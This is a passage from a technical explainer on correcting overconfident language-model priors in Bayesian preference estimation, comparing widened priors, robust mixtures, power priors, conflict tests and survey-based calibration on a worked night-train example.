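The first term inside the brackets is the squared gap between the model's guess and the estimate from the choices, and the second is the part of that squared gap expected from chance. In the example, $\hat\tau^2 = 4 - 0.25 = 3.75$, and the estimate becomes −0.88. With only one coefficient, this width is very unstable, because a few choices that happen to agree with the guess can reduce it to zero, which keeps the estimate fixed at the guess. The method works better when several coefficients share one width. On an air-quality dataset where the language model's prior raised prediction error by 17.5%,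 Zou and Liu's version reduced that increase to 4.3%.

### Mixing in a vague prior

A *robust mixture* keeps the model's prior but adds a second, vague one in case the first is badly wrong:

$$p(\beta) = w\,\mathcal{N}(\beta\mid m_0,\tau^2) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{N}(\beta\mid 0,\tau_0^2)$$

The learner updates each component in the usual way. It also updates the weight $w$, according to how well each component predicted the choices:

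$$w' = \frac{w f_1}{w f_1 + (1-w) f_0}$$

where $f_1$ is the density of $\hat\beta$ under a normal distribution with mean $m_0$ and variance $\tau^2 + 1/(nI)$, and $f_0$ is the same for the vague component.

Suppose the model's prior starts with a weight of 0.9 and the vague component has a standard deviation of 1. After five choices, the model's prior has a weight of 0.69 and the estimate is 0.53. After 20, the weight is 0.01 and the estimate is −0.78. If the 20 choices had matched the model's guess instead, the weight would have risen to 0.97. The mixture therefore does almost as well as the model's prior alone when the guess is good. It also protects against a prior that rules out the person's true preference, provided the vague component doesn't rule it out too.

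Zou and Liu tested a mixture of this kind on language-model priors. The mixture kept about 90% of the benefit on two datasets where the model's guesses were good. When the true coefficients were random, it halved the harm that remained after fitting the prior's width to the data. Across 18 outside problems, its error was at most 7.5% higher than that of the best prior in hindsight.

### Discounting synthetic answers

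When the prior comes from simulated choices, as in the bandit experiments, the designer can count each one as a fraction of a real choice. A *power prior* does this by raising the likelihood of the synthetic data $S$ to a power $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\beta\mid D,S) \propto p(D\mid\beta)\;p(S\mid\beta)^{a}\;p_0(\beta)$$

where $p_0$ is a vague starting prior. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1/16 has a precision of 256, the same as 1,280 synthetic choices with 0.2 units of information each. With $a = 0.01$, they count as 12.8 choices, and the estimate after 20 real ones is −0.22, ignoring the small effect of $p_0$. With $a = 1/256$, they count as 5, and the result is the same as widening the prior 16 times. For normal distributions, discounting by $a$ and multiplying the standard deviation by $1/\sqrt{a}$ are the same operation.

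Several recent papers apply this idea to AI-generated data. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (2025) builds power priors from an AI system's predicted labels, and *Foundation Priors* (2025) introduces a trust parameter with the same role. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) places power-like discounts and ridge regression in one family, whose members differ in how much weight they give synthetic observations. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) points out that weighting synthetic and real data equally is itself a naive choice of prior.

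None of these formulas gives the right value of $a$. If the 1,280 synthetic answers carry only as much information as five real choices, $a$ should be 5/1,280, but measuring that requires data from real people. Pershin and colleagues' bandit is the closest test of such a discount on a language model's answers.

Discounting synthetic answers also leaves their errors uncorrected. *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (2026) instead adjusts the distribution that generates the answers until chosen averages match real data. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) uses real data to estimate how closely the errors in real and synthetic data are related, and gives synthetic data no influence when those errors are unrelated. Its guarantee that useless synthetic data will do no harm holds for large samples, so it offers little protection when a user has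 made only a few choices.

### Testing for conflict

A *prior–data conflict* test asks whether the observed choices would be surprising if the prior were right. For a single coefficient, the learner can calculate

$$z = \frac{\hat\beta - m_0}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \dfrac{1}{nI}}}$$

and look up the probability of a value at least this far from zero under a standard normal distribution. In the example, $z$ is −2.0 after five choices, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. After 20 choices it is −4.0, which would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The learner could then discard the model's prior and start again from a vague one, using the same choices.

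The test has little power when the user has made few choices, which is when the prior has most influence. Checking after every choice also raises the false alarm rate above the stated one. When the test finds a conflict, it can't identify the cause. The user may have unusual tastes, they may have booked for somebody else, or the choice model may lack the attribute they cared about.

Zou and Liu tested a simpler rule of this kind, which they call a trust gate. It keeps the language model's centre $m_0$ only if

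$$\lVert m_0 - \hat\beta_{\text{weak}}\rVert \le \lVert\hat\beta_{\text{weak}}\rVert$$

where $\hat\beta_{\text{weak}}$ is the estimate with a standard normal prior. In other words, the model's guess has to be at least as close to that estimate as zero is. The gate rejected the prior in 91% of trials when the true coefficients were random. But on the air-quality data it accepted the harmful prior every time, because the true coefficients were large. If a user's estimated coefficient is 5 and the model's guess is 1, the guess passes, since it is closer to 5 than zero is, and a narrow prior will then hold the estimate near 1. At worst, the gate's error was 13.9% above the best choice in hindsight, nearly twice the worst figure for the mixture.

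The table applies each correction to the night-train user, assuming throughout that the user's choices point to a coefficient of −1. The conflict test uses a 1% threshold and replaces the model's prior with a standard normal.

| Correction | Choices until the estimate reaches zero | Estimate after 20 choices | Tests on language-model priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,280 | 0.97 | |
| Standard deviation × 16 | 5 | −0.60 | Arcanjo and colleagues, on travellers' choices |
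| Width set by the choices | 3 | −0.88 | Zou and Liu, on regressions |
| Robust mixture | 9 | −0.78 | Zou and Liu, on regressions |
| Power prior, $a = 0.01$ | 13 | −0.22 | Pershin and colleagues, with a related discount |
| Conflict test | 9 | −0.80 | Zou and Liu, with the trust gate only |

The mixture looks like the best default when the designer has no data from other users. It is only slightly slower than widening the prior for this user, and it loses less for users whose preferences the model guessed correctly. But Zou and Liu's regressions predicted quantities such as house prices, and nobody has yet reported a test of robust mixtures on language-model priors for one person's choices.

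### Scoring the model on a small survey

The corrections so far either use an arbitrary constant or wait for the new user's choices. A small survey can set the width before that user arrives, in the same spirit as Cooke's calibration questions. The designer asks the language model for a prior on each of $K$ respondents, estimates their coefficients $\hat\beta_k$ from their choices, and computes

$$c^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(\hat\beta_k - m_k)^2 - s_k^2}{\tau_k^2}$$

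where $m_k$ and $\tau_k$ are the centre and standard deviation of the model's prior for respondent $k$, and $s_k$ is the standard error of $\hat\beta_k$. Subtracting $s_k^2$ removes the part of the gap that comes from having seen only a few of that person's choices. The factor $c$ then multiplies the width of every new prior.

Suppose 20 travellers each make 20 choices, so $s_k^2$ is 0.25. If the average squared gap between the estimates and the model's guesses is 1.25, then $c^2 = (1.25 - 0.25)\times 256 = 256$, and the priors should be 16 times as wide. The corrected prior would then take 5 choices to bring to zero. With so few people, the average squared gap has a standard error of about 0.4, so the number could plausibly be between 4 and 8, but this uncertainty is small compared with the 1,280 choices the original prior required. The designer can also use the survey to correct an error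 that the guesses share. If the respondents' coefficients are 0.5 lower than the guesses on average, the designer can lower the centre of every prior by 0.5.

A model's widths may be wrong even relative to one another, so using the survey to set one fixed width for everybody may work just as well. Scoring the model makes most sense when the survey has fewer than about 25 respondents or covers an older product whose attributes only partly match the new one's. At about 25 respondents, Arcanjo and colleagues' survey averages made the language model's averages unnecessary.

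Most of the evidence that known answers can help correct the widths of a language model's distributions comes from fixed quantities such as correlations. The closest test for preferences is by Wojtowicz and colleagues, who used other participants' choices to decide how much weight to give a person's statements.
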